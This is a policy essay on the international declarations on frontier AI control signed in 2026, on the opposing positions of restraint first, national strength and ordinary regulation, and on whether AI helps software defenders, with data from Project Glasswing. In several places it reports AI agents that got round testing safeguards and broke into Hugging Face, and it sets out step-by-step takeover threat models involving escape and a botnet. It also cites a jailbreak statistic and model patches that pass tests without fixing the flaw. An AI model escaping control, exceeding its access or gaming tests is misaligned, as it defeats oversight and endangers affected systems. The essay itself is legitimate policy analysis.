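Støre and Stubb launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September. They and the other signatories point to recent cases in which AI systems got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The full text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three requests:

- *Companies* should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release, and give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
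- *Governments and regional organisations* should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- *UN member states* should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI crosses certain thresholds of capability.

*Verification* means checking that a party to an agreement is keeping its promises. It would partly address Guterres's worry about pauses that nobody can check. But the signatories agreed only to "explore" an institution, and they did not name the thresholds. They also asked companies for mandatory testing, though only a government can make testing mandatory.

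Twenty countries and the European Commission signed at the launch, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. In *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries the next day. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were not among the signatories. According to Gill, 32 states and the Commission had signed by 20 November.

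### The Paris Call

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Companies as well as governments signed this one. The full text, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), is longer and more detailed than the Call for Control.

The signatories promise to set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It would cover, in particular, cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that escape human control. They also agree to publish their evaluation findings, except sensitive ones, in a standard format and to create a shared public collection of them. A small country that can't test a model could then at least read what others had found.

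Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and will have mechanisms to shut models down, even during training and internal use. Governments recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. They also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

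The signatories also commit to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, and they call rapid alert systems essential. They recognise the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but nobody has to report a particular kind of incident to anyone by a particular time.

Published counts of the signatories differ. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, listed six countries and ten companies on 10 November. The Dutch government's list adds the United Kingdom, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the Japanese firm Sakana AI, for a total of nine countries and nine companies. Gill counted 17 states and 10 developers on 20 November, and three days later Macron cited 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. Late signatures probably explain most of the growth, but Macron was also counting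 leaders rather than countries, and Finland's president and prime minister both signed the Call for Control.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face signed the Paris Call at its launch. Google and Meta did not, and none of the companies on the launch lists is Chinese. The governments of the United States and China did not sign either, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

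### The Bridgetown Call to Action

The third text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, came out of the summit in Barbados on 23 November. It urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants proposed regional pools of the specialised chips that run AI, so that every country could have a basic level of computing power. Mottley said they had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

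The organisers planned no negotiated outcome and left military uses of AI off the agenda. They expected a senior American diplomat and some Chinese experts to attend. Attendance is a much weaker commitment than a signature, but the summit gave both countries a way to take part without endorsing anything.

None of the three texts is legally binding, and the Call for Control and the Paris Call have no deadlines. The only prominent deadline comes from Guterres, who asked for a framework within a year, but states are not bound by it.

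The texts also contain little about defensive AI. Governments and companies could carry out almost everything in them by testing models, publishing results and reporting incidents, without building any new defensive tools together. Shared evaluation tools and alert systems come closest to joint defensive work, and some of those would probably use AI. But none of the three texts includes anything like Bengio's proposal for a joint network of laboratories that build defensive AI. Governments have so far supported partnership mostly for common oversight.

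### The problem of enforcement

Critics argue that declarations like these will change little because signatories face no penalty for ignoring them. The French safety group CeSIA said the Paris Call is too weak. Its signatories did not agree on any shared risk limits, such as a level of capability at which every developer would have to stop. Without such limits, each company can still decide for itself how much risk to take without breaking its commitments.

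For example, the commitment to shutdown mechanisms requires developers to have an off switch, but not to use it when a monitor raises an alarm. The commitment covers internal use, so it would apply to a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach. But OpenAI's staff could already have stopped that test in June, and chose not to.

Some critics support international action but want more of it, sooner. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, responded this way to the September speeches and statements. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed the calls for coordination but said that the urgency required practical solutions. Four days later Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, answered the Call for Control by demanding immediate limits on *recursive self-improvement*, the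 use of AI to build better AI. The Call for Control itself does not name a specific activity that companies would have to restrict.

In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron argued that companies should have to agree to the principles of the Paris Call before they get access to markets. This answers the complaint about weak enforcement, and it could put pressure on Google and Meta, which have customers all over the world, even if the US government never signs. It is the same idea as Mottley's condition of sale, but with larger economies behind it.

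Market access would give companies a reason to sign, but it would not make the promises any firmer. A company could accept the principles and still decide that outside evaluation of its newest model was not "appropriate". Governments would first have to turn such phrases into definite rules. The threat of losing market access would also do little about a developer that lets anyone download its model for free and has no sales to lose.

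Gill answers more modestly that the framework does not need powers of its own if countries use it to write and enforce national rules. On this view, a declaration is useful because it gives governments common terms and tests to start from and later agreements can build on it. There are already some signs of this. The Paris signatories cited the Call for Control as groundwork for their own text, and Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said that the Bridgetown summit had heeded it, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

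So far, though, the texts have mainly led to more signatures and further texts. The oldest is less than three months old, so it is too soon to expect new laws. A growing list of signatories does not show that any laboratory has changed what it does. Better evidence would be signatory governments passing laws that require outside evaluation, or a company reporting a near miss that it could have kept quiet.

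The next attempt may come through the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said in September that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during the United Kingdom's G20 presidency. After the Paris meeting, Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported that the British government still intended to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. The United States and China, which stayed off the launch lists in September and November, would then take part in the talks, and any agreement would need their consent.

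## The opposing cases: restraint first, national strength, and ordinary regulation

An agreement at the G20 would have to overcome objections from three groups that agree on little. Some think no defence will hold against AI more capable than its defenders, so development has to slow down or stop. Others think safety depends mainly on which country leads, and would work with allies first and with rivals later, if at all. A third group likes many of the defensive measures but sees no good reason to plan policy around a catastrophe.

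### Why a defence might not hold

*Offense / Defense balance in AI safety*, by the campaign group PauseAI, compares attackers and defenders field by field. It points out that an attacker needs only one flaw in a program, while defenders have to find them all because they can't know which one the attacker will use. Defenders then have to write a fix and get every user to install it, which can take months. A virus copies itself, but people have to make and deliver each dose of a vaccine. If an AI much smarter than people invents a new technology, nobody will have prepared for it. PauseAI thinks digital signatures could give defenders the advantage against fabricated media, but it concludes from the other fields that people should not build the technology at all.

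People can now measure how well this argument describes software, but it also applies more generally. Suppose a hostile AI could cause a catastrophe in any of five fields, such as computer networks or biology, and defenders have a 95 percent chance of stopping it in each one. If the outcomes are independent, an AI that tries all five has a 23 percent chance of succeeding in at least one. If it can try only once, it will pick the field where the defenders are weakest, and their strength in the other four won't help them.

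Defenders often rely on several imperfect layers. If an attacker has to get past three safeguards that each miss one attack in five, and the safeguards fail independently, only one attack in 125 will get past all three. But this works only when the same attack has to get past every layer, so three safeguards around a power grid do nothing to stop a pathogen.

The law also handicaps defensive AI. A defensive AI that does what its owners want will have to obey the law, because its owners are liable if it doesn't. It can't enter another company's servers without permission, even to remove a rogue agent, and a court's permission may have no force in another country. A hostile AI can copy itself onto hacked machines and hire people with stolen money. Governments could give defensive AI wider powers, like those of the police, but a system allowed to enter any computer would be very dangerous if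 it malfunctioned or the wrong people controlled it.

Some people who build AI accept part of this argument. In a footnote to his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders.

The argument assumes that winning in one field is enough to cause a catastrophe, and that the attacker's AI is roughly as capable as the defenders' or better. It also treats an attack as a single event, which I think is its weakest point. To take over, an AI would probably have to escape from its developer, find computers to run on, obtain money or helpers, get some kind of weapon, and avoid notice throughout. If it has an 80 percent chance of succeeding at each step, it will complete all five only about one time in three. The defenders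 need to stop it at only one step. They also start with most of the world's computers and money, and can ask for help openly.

This reply is much weaker when an early step does irreversible harm, as releasing a pathogen might. It also weakens as the gap in ability grows, since a far more capable AI could find a route that nobody was watching. People who put restraint first expect a large gap, while those who favour defensive AI expect the defenders to have trustworthy models close to the frontier.

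### A climb to Armageddon

Defences that work only for a while might also do harm, by making a later failure worse. *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, compares AI developers to a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but not reach the top, so she would fall from a height that could kill her instead of one that would break a few bones. Anyone sure that this would happen should refuse to give her the chalk.

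For AI, the argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure will happen at some point. The paper suggests counting only events that directly kill at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect things to go.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure, because AI keeps improving while they hold the failure off.
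4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

It follows that people should not provide the safety measures. For example, if the damage from a first failure doubled with each year of progress, a safeguard that delayed the failure by three years would make it eight times as bad.

Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and don't conclude that companies should carry on without safeguards. They leave the policy open, but mention bans on some research, restrictions on hardware, and a move away from certain kinds of safety work. Someone who believes all four premises has an obvious alternative to withholding safeguards, which is to stop AI development. The paper therefore fits the case for restraint better than a case for recklessness.

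An optimist can deny premise 1. If the safeguard in the example also lowers the chance of a failure ever happening to 10 percent, the expected damage is a tenth of eight, or 0.8, compared with 1 for the early failure. The safeguard is then worth having, as it would be for any chance of failure below one in eight.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve that much and keep improving as the danger grows. Every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people, such as the programmers who write it or the official who has to cut the power. OpenAI's decision in June to let its test continue after an alert is a good example. They also argue that near-perfect safety requires great precision, while a powerful system can do enormous damage at random. Finally, even if AI's ability to protect people grew as fast as its ability to harm them, chance would sometimes put harm ahead, and the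 later this happened, the worse it would be. These are reasons to think a failure is likely, but the argument requires a stronger claim than that.

Another reply is to limit the damage if AI causes a disaster. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary measures of this kind, such as antiviral drugs, unless they encourage people to build more powerful AI faster. They also accept that some measures both prevent disasters and limit the damage. These are large concessions, because much of resilience consists of these two kinds of measures. However, they expect efforts to limit damage to be of little use in a final catastrophe, because harm is much easier to cause than to undo.

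One can also count later failures, not just the first. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people and then a town of 30,000, and only the village can be saved. If it is saved, the first successful attack is the much larger one on the town, but saving the village is still plainly right. People might also learn from a failure. Cappelen and colleagues think it is naive to expect one bad fall to end all climbing, but admit they have no conclusive argument against people who rely on such learning.

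I most doubt the premise that all safety measures work like chalk. Some do, such as a patch that hides a model's bad behaviour without removing the cause. But if a company used an AI monitor to catch small failures, and stopped when the monitor raised an alarm, it would notice the climber slipping while she was still near the ground. The Hugging Face breach was a slip of this kind. It killed nobody, so it would not count as a failure in the paper's sense, but it helped to change Amodei's mind about how fast the industry should go.

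### Slowing down or stopping

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on AI companies to make their models more capable at a slower rate. One reason was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was the Hugging Face breach. He thought that a group of agents with the same faults but greater abilities could have caused catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months, such a group might be able to take over the internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

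He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
- *Democratic coordination.* Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because it would be legally difficult for competitors to arrange by themselves.
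- *Global coordination.* Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. His argument is close to Carlsmith's case for slowing down during the "sweet spot".

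Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that competition for customers makes the risks worse, but objected to leaving the industry in charge of slowing itself down. He noted that Anthropic was then winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slower race would suit the leading company, but that doesn't make the argument for slowing down wrong. Embedded evaluators would answer part of Karpf's objection if they could publish their findings.

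Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. On 23 September they proposed a ban on superintelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Their bill, which has not become law, would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier models, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as evading shutdown commands, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligent system. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

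*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, and the second covers systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second is so wide that a court might find that some existing models meet it. The ban would then apply to products that millions of people use, as well as to a future danger.

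Sanders and Casar also want the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, so restraint first can be compatible with partnership. Their partnership would enforce a limit but would not necessarily build defences, and it would have serious drawbacks. People who have drafted agreements for an international halt accept that the world would lose some benefits of AI, that the United States would give up its lead, and that inspections might expose secrets, but they think an uncontrolled race would be worse.

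The best reply to restraint is that people would still need defences against the models already available. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), of the research organisation RAND, collected test scores for more than 5,000 language models and found that the model size needed for a given score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri also estimated the computing power needed for campaigns of disinformation, voice-cloning fraud and sexual extortion, and found that nearly all of them would run on consumer equipment. Ten older data-centre chips, available second-hand for a few thousand dollars, would be more than enough for any campaign in the study.

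Puri assumed that models with fewer than 30 billion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside a model, would be good enough for these jobs, though he accepts that nobody has fully proved this. If he is right, a limit on the largest models would do little about such crimes. Governments couldn't easily fix this by lowering the limit, because the ordinary business and research uses he measured needed more computing power than the attacks.

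A supporter of restraint can reasonably answer that a superintelligence, unlike a wave of fraud, might kill everyone. Restraint and AI defences deal with different dangers, and a country could adopt both. It would have to choose only if building the defences required the same frontier models that restraint was meant to prevent.

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) doubts that people concerned with safety should spend so much time debating whether an intelligence explosion is near and whether pacing would stop it. An *intelligence explosion* is a runaway process in which AI improves itself faster and faster. If AI could become dangerous without one, preventing an explosion would not be enough.

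### National strength

The United States government has been the most prominent opponent of global rules for AI. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 aimed at "global AI dominance" and called the AI race "America's to win". That September, Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to bring AI under centralised control and global governance. He said so again at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

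A year after the UN speech, the administration did back an AI safety agreement, but made it with companies. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Amodei, Huang, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee at each company to evaluate the results. The steps are voluntary, though Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that about ten people would join a committee to oversee it.

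Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president welcomed the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord does state that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. Its use of external auditors resembles the independent evaluation in the Paris Call, so the administration seems to object less to outside checks than to letting an international body impose them. The administration has also taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, a form of partnership that needs no global institution.

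Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) defends national strength more fully. It describes two possible worlds in 2028. In one, the United States and its allies have kept advanced chips from China and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models. American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead, which gives democracies time to set the rules. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, Chinese hackers use them to get into important systems around the world, and cheap Chinese AI spreads through poorer countries.

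The argument is partly about power. AI could do the work of the informers, censors and police on whom authoritarian governments depend, and new models could give an army new abilities within weeks. Anthropic also thinks a large lead would make AI safer, because in a close race companies are under pressure to skip tests and governments are reluctant to impose rules. According to the paper, only three of China's 13 leading AI companies had published any safety test results as of 2025. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

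Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on safety, but thinks such talks have the best prospects when the United States has a large advantage. In June, Amodei turned the same idea into a plan for a coalition, made up at first of democracies. Members would share chips, deny them to adversaries, coordinate their safety rules, and defend each other with AI and against it. Countries that met the coalition's standards could join later, and ideally the whole world would. The plan resembles Bengio's network of democratic laboratories, but Bengio wanted rules against using the work for military dominance, while Amodei's coalition would produce AI-powered drones as well as cyberdefences.

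The case depends on the leading country being able to keep its lead and being willing to use it for safety. It also needs a reason to think the leader will be safe from its own mistakes. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from OpenAI, one of the most advanced companies in the leading country. A bigger lead over China would not have contained them, though it might have made OpenAI feel less hurried.

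If each side will negotiate seriously only when it is well ahead, the two will never be willing at the same time. China might prefer to catch up before it talks, especially if it thinks the chip controls are meant to keep it behind for good. Anthropic could answer that a country with little hope of catching up has more reason to accept an offer. That is possible, but weaker parties sometimes reject a deal because they don't trust the stronger one to keep it.

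National strength and pacing depend on each other, because a country that slows down alone loses some of its lead. Anthropic estimated in May that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. Suppose the lead is six months. If American companies slow to half speed and Chinese companies do not, the lead will disappear in a year, and the slowdown will have delayed American AI by only six months. Unless China slows down too, each month of American delay shortens the lead by a month. The one or two years that Amodei hopes to gain would then use up all of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes to secure.

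Anthropic's own account of how China keeps up makes this less bleak. If Chinese companies depend heavily on copying American models, slower progress in America will also slow them down. A month's delay for safety work would then shorten America's lead by less than a month. Anthropic cannot cite the copying as evidence that America must hurry without also accepting this consequence. It also has a commercial interest, because the measures it recommends would weaken its Chinese competitors.

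### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the picture of AI on which most of the other positions depend. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool, like electricity or the internet, and not a separate species that may become superintelligent and escape human control. They stress in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) that normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable. Electricity changed almost everything, but it took decades because factories had to reorganise before they could use it well.

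They favour resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk, and they accept that defenders can use AI too. They would put most defences against misuse outside the model. A request to a model for a persuasive email often doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud. An email filter can check where the message came from and what its links do, so it is a better place to stop the fraud.

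Narayanan and Kapoor reject drastic policies that make sense only if superintelligence is coming. They argue that strict efforts to stop powerful AI from spreading would concentrate it in a few companies or governments, making society less resilient if AI turns out to be a normal technology. On this view, Barbados might reasonably ask for help with its incident response teams, but a global agency to prevent an AI takeover would be a distraction or worse.

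Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a machine-learning conference in July that their framework is correct unless there is some future discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously, but doesn't think any single laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work.

Narayanan's most recent statement on the subject is a short note, online by late September 2026. Anthropic had published a chart showing how much of its development work AI was doing, and some readers took it as a sign of a coming intelligence explosion. Narayanan replied that handing tasks to AI is several steps away from automating a whole process, and that automating a process is not the same as faster progress. He observed that many software teams already had AI write almost all their code, but they still needed people and were releasing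 software only moderately faster, and it was unclear how much users had gained.

Narayanan expects people to keep the jobs that are hardest to specify, and he welcomes this because it gives them regular chances to check what AI is doing. The danger would come from full recursive self-improvement, a closed loop in which AI builds better AI without those checks. He thinks regulating this loop would be much better than regulating superintelligence or limiting the computing power that developers use.

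So a leading sceptic of catastrophe now favours a rule that many people worried about catastrophe also want. In September, the Future of Life Institute asked for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legal "speed limits" to prevent the full version of it. They would probably disagree about where to draw the line, but limiting recursive self-improvement is a more promising basis for agreement than the word "superintelligence".

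The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that the exception may already have begun. Amodei believes recursive self-improvement is starting, while Narayanan sees automated tasks with people still between them. Better data on how much faster research is going overall, not only on how much of it AI does, would help settle this. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates the direction of AI from its speed and scale. A person can doubt that AI will compress a century of progress into a decade and still accept that AI is moving towards automating its own development.

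I think slow adoption protects people from some dangers better than others. A hospital may take ten years to reorganise its work around AI, and any harm from that reorganisation will also arrive slowly. But an attacker can use AI against the hospital before it has reorganised. Hugging Face was exposed to OpenAI's agents whether or not it had chosen to use them.

### Where the positions overlap

Amodei has held parts of every position in this section within seven months. In May his company argued for a large American lead. In June he called for ordinary regulation modelled on aviation, with mandatory outside testing for four kinds of risk and government power to block a dangerous model. In September he asked the industry to slow down and then signed Trump's voluntary accord. In November he called stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, and wrote that the same AI systems, "pointed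 in the right direction", are likely to be among the best defences against careless or malicious AI. He also praised the hotline with China but wanted to keep the export controls.

These views can be combined. Chip controls would create a lead, the lead would allow a slowdown, evaluators would check that companies used the time well, and talks with China would make the slowdown last longer. The talks are the weakest part of this plan, because China has to agree to slow down alongside a rival that is openly trying to keep it behind. Still, the plan shows that the positions largely answer separate questions, so people can combine them in many ways.

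The table below compares the proposal for joint defence with its three rivals. Few people have answered all five questions directly, so some entries give the answer that best fits the rest of the position.

| Question | Joint defence | Restraint first | National strength | Ordinary regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does AI help defenders more than attackers? | Often enough, if defenders get the tools first | No, in at least one field where a single defeat would be a catastrophe | It helps whichever side has the better models and more chips | Often, when it supports ordinary security and public health |
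| Can people trust AI to watch other AI? | Yes, for many jobs, if people test the monitors | Not once the AI under watch is much more capable | Companies and their own governments should decide, with outside auditors | As one safeguard, while people keep checking the process |
| Is harm from AI enough like climate change to need a common response? | Yes, because it crosses borders and no country can stop it alone | Yes, but the response should be a limit on development | No, because AI is also a source of military power | For some harms, though many need local remedies |
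| Will countries agree before a disaster? | They can, and should start now | They must, because there may be no recovery afterwards | Allies can, and rivals may once one side is well ahead | They can improve resilience now without agreeing about catastrophe |
| Can rivals and unequal countries share defences? | Yes, at least some of them | They should share limits and inspections first | Allies should share fully, and rivals only a little | Yes, where the tools are useful anyway |

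## Does AI help defenders of software more than attackers?

The joint-defence proposal and its rivals differ on whether AI helps defenders or attackers more. This is easiest to check in software, where companies publish counts of the flaws they find and repair, governments test models on simulated networks, and criminals have used AI for long enough to leave some evidence.

### From a flaw to a repair

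A software flaw is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider misuse it, for instance to read other people's passwords. Removing one takes four steps. Someone has to find the flaw and confirm that it is real. Someone then has to write a repair, called a *patch*, and test that it fixes the flaw without breaking anything else. Next, the program's makers have to distribute the patch, sometimes through other companies that have built the program into their own products. Finally, everyone who runs the program has to install the patch.

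AI speeds up some steps in fixing software flaws much more than others. A model can read code continuously, so finding flaws has become much faster and cheaper. It can also draft a patch in minutes, although testing the patch takes longer. AI helps less with distributing patches, which depends on release schedules and on companies agreeing when to tell the public about a flaw. It often helps least with installation. A hospital may have to wait to install a patch until it can safely switch off a scanner, and the maker of an old router may have stopped issuing patches.

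Attackers have less to do than defenders. They need one flaw and a program that takes advantage of it, called an *exploit*. They may not have to find the flaw themselves, because anyone who compares the old code with the patched code can see where the mistake was. Publishing a patch therefore starts a race between attackers writing an exploit and users installing the patch.

Even if AI helps defenders move faster, software users can become more exposed if it speeds up attackers more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers used to need 60 days to exploit a published flaw and users installed the patch within 30 days, so no one was exposed. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 1 day and the users' time to 15, users are exposed for up to 14 days.

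Exposure here is the users' time minus the attackers' time, or zero if the users are faster. Attackers in the example have little left to gain, since cutting their time from a day to an hour would add less than a day of exposure. If users could install patches in 2 days, however, exposure would fall from 14 days to 1. AI could therefore favour attackers at first and defenders later, provided that installation gets faster.

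An average can hide the slowest users. If 95 percent of 10,000 computers get the patch within 15 days and the rest never do, attackers can keep targeting the remaining 500 indefinitely. The example also counts only the days after the flaw becomes public. If attackers find it 40 days earlier, users are exposed for those 40 days however quickly they install the patch afterwards. Much of the hope for defensive AI in software is that it will find flaws before attackers do.

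### Finding flaws and writing patches

DARPA, the US military's research agency, set a useful baseline in August 2025 with the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. The organisers planted flaws in real programs, and teams entered AI systems that had to find and repair them without human help but could use conventional security tools. Bengio and colleagues report that the systems found 77 percent of the planted flaws, along with others that nobody had planted. According to DARPA's announcement, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), they found 54 of the 70 planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task.

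The contest is good evidence that AI could already do the first two steps cheaply in 2025. But the organisers knew what most of the flaws were, which made it easier to judge a repair. The contest also didn't require outside programmers to accept the patches or hospitals to install them.

Flaws in real software can be much harder to repair. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, who work for the password company 1Password, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious and complicated ones. In some trials the model had one attempt, while in others it could check its work with a testing tool and try again, or explore the code freely. The researchers also varied how much correct information the model received. They counted a patch as a success only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw and introduced no errors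 elsewhere in the program.

Both models had a low success rate. They often closed only some of the routes to a flaw, or added a check that passed the tests without removing the cause. Six hard cases can't show how often AI patches fail in general, and stronger models have come out since. But they are a reason not to assume that a patch drafted in minutes fixes the flaw. An incomplete patch may be worse than a late one, because users think they are safe while attackers can study the patch for clues.

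### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give defenders early use of Mythos, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. Partner companies use it on their own software. Anthropic also looks for flaws in *open-source* programs, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and reports them to the *maintainers*, the people who look after those programs. Many maintainers are volunteers. The project comes close to directly testing Forethought's idea that defenders should get useful tools first.

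Language models have become better at finding software flaws. On one academic test, they went from finding under 20 percent of flaws at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

Repairs have not kept up with findings. The security firm VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger as of 2 November, of which 217 were marked as fixed (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). Another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Since early September, the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

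A success rate of 217 out of 37,966 is unfair, because maintainers could hardly be expected to repair flaws that Anthropic had not reported to them. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis by a German website, compares the review with Anthropic's dashboard. Anthropic had reported only 5,087 of the findings. The dashboard also lists 629 flaws as patched, because it includes those that maintainers patched without answering the report. That is about 12 percent of the reported flaws, while 217 would be about 4 percent.

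Many of the reports were also new. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 2,096 reports awaiting a fix in early September, so more than half of the 4,866 probably arrived in the following two months. The ledger doesn't include flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Those fixes could be the larger part of the project's benefit, but outsiders can't measure them. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, which may help explain why its review is so harsh.

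Even 12 percent is low, mainly because people have to check what the models find. By October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had been able to review only about 6,000. It then offered maintainers a scanning service, and some projects chose to receive reports that nobody had checked. According to KIberblick, there were nearly 5,000 of these unchecked reports.

This moves the backlog without reducing it. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck. They confirmed six as minor and had not yet assessed the other nine. KIberblick also cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 percent of flaws as critical or high severity, while maintainers gave 51.3 percent those ratings. A volunteer may spend an evening checking a false alarm that took the model very little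 computation to produce.

KIberblick runs a much smaller AI search. It checks every finding before reporting it, and 80 percent of its 120 reports have led to a repair. The site has an interest in presenting its service well, and 120 reports are much easier to handle than 5,000. Still, the contrast suggests that spending more on checking, and perhaps finding fewer flaws, is a good way to get more of them fixed.

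The number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. VulnCheck attributes this to other people finding the same flaws while the reports wait. If that is right, waiting is dangerous because some of them could be attackers. It would also make each repair more valuable, since a patch can prevent an attack only if someone else would have found the flaw.

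### More known flaws, and more patches

More than 100,000 software flaws were recorded worldwide in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent.

Far more flaws were recorded in 2026 than in 2025, so a steady share would mean more exploited flaws. If the share applies to both years, attackers used about 1,400 of the flaws recorded in 2026 against real victims, and fewer than 700 of those from 2025.

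However, the number of recorded flaws reflects how hard people are looking for them, and is a poor measure of whether attackers or defenders are ahead. Twice as many recorded flaws doesn't mean software is twice as dangerous, because once a flaw is recorded, defenders know about it and can usually get a patch, while an attacker may have secretly used an unrecorded one for years. On the other hand, attackers may not yet have got round to using the flaws recorded in October.

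The same problem affects the results of Glasswing. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the main public catalogue of flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. At the usual rate, they would have exploited about six. VulnCheck takes the low number as a sign that the flaws are not very useful to attackers, but the number would also be low if the project had worked and defenders had repaired the flaws in time.

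Microsoft's figures are more encouraging. The company fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Microsoft owns its code, employs the engineers who patch it, and can send the patches straight to customers' computers, so it doesn't need to persuade a volunteer to read a report. AI can help a rich company in this position fix more flaws as well as find more.

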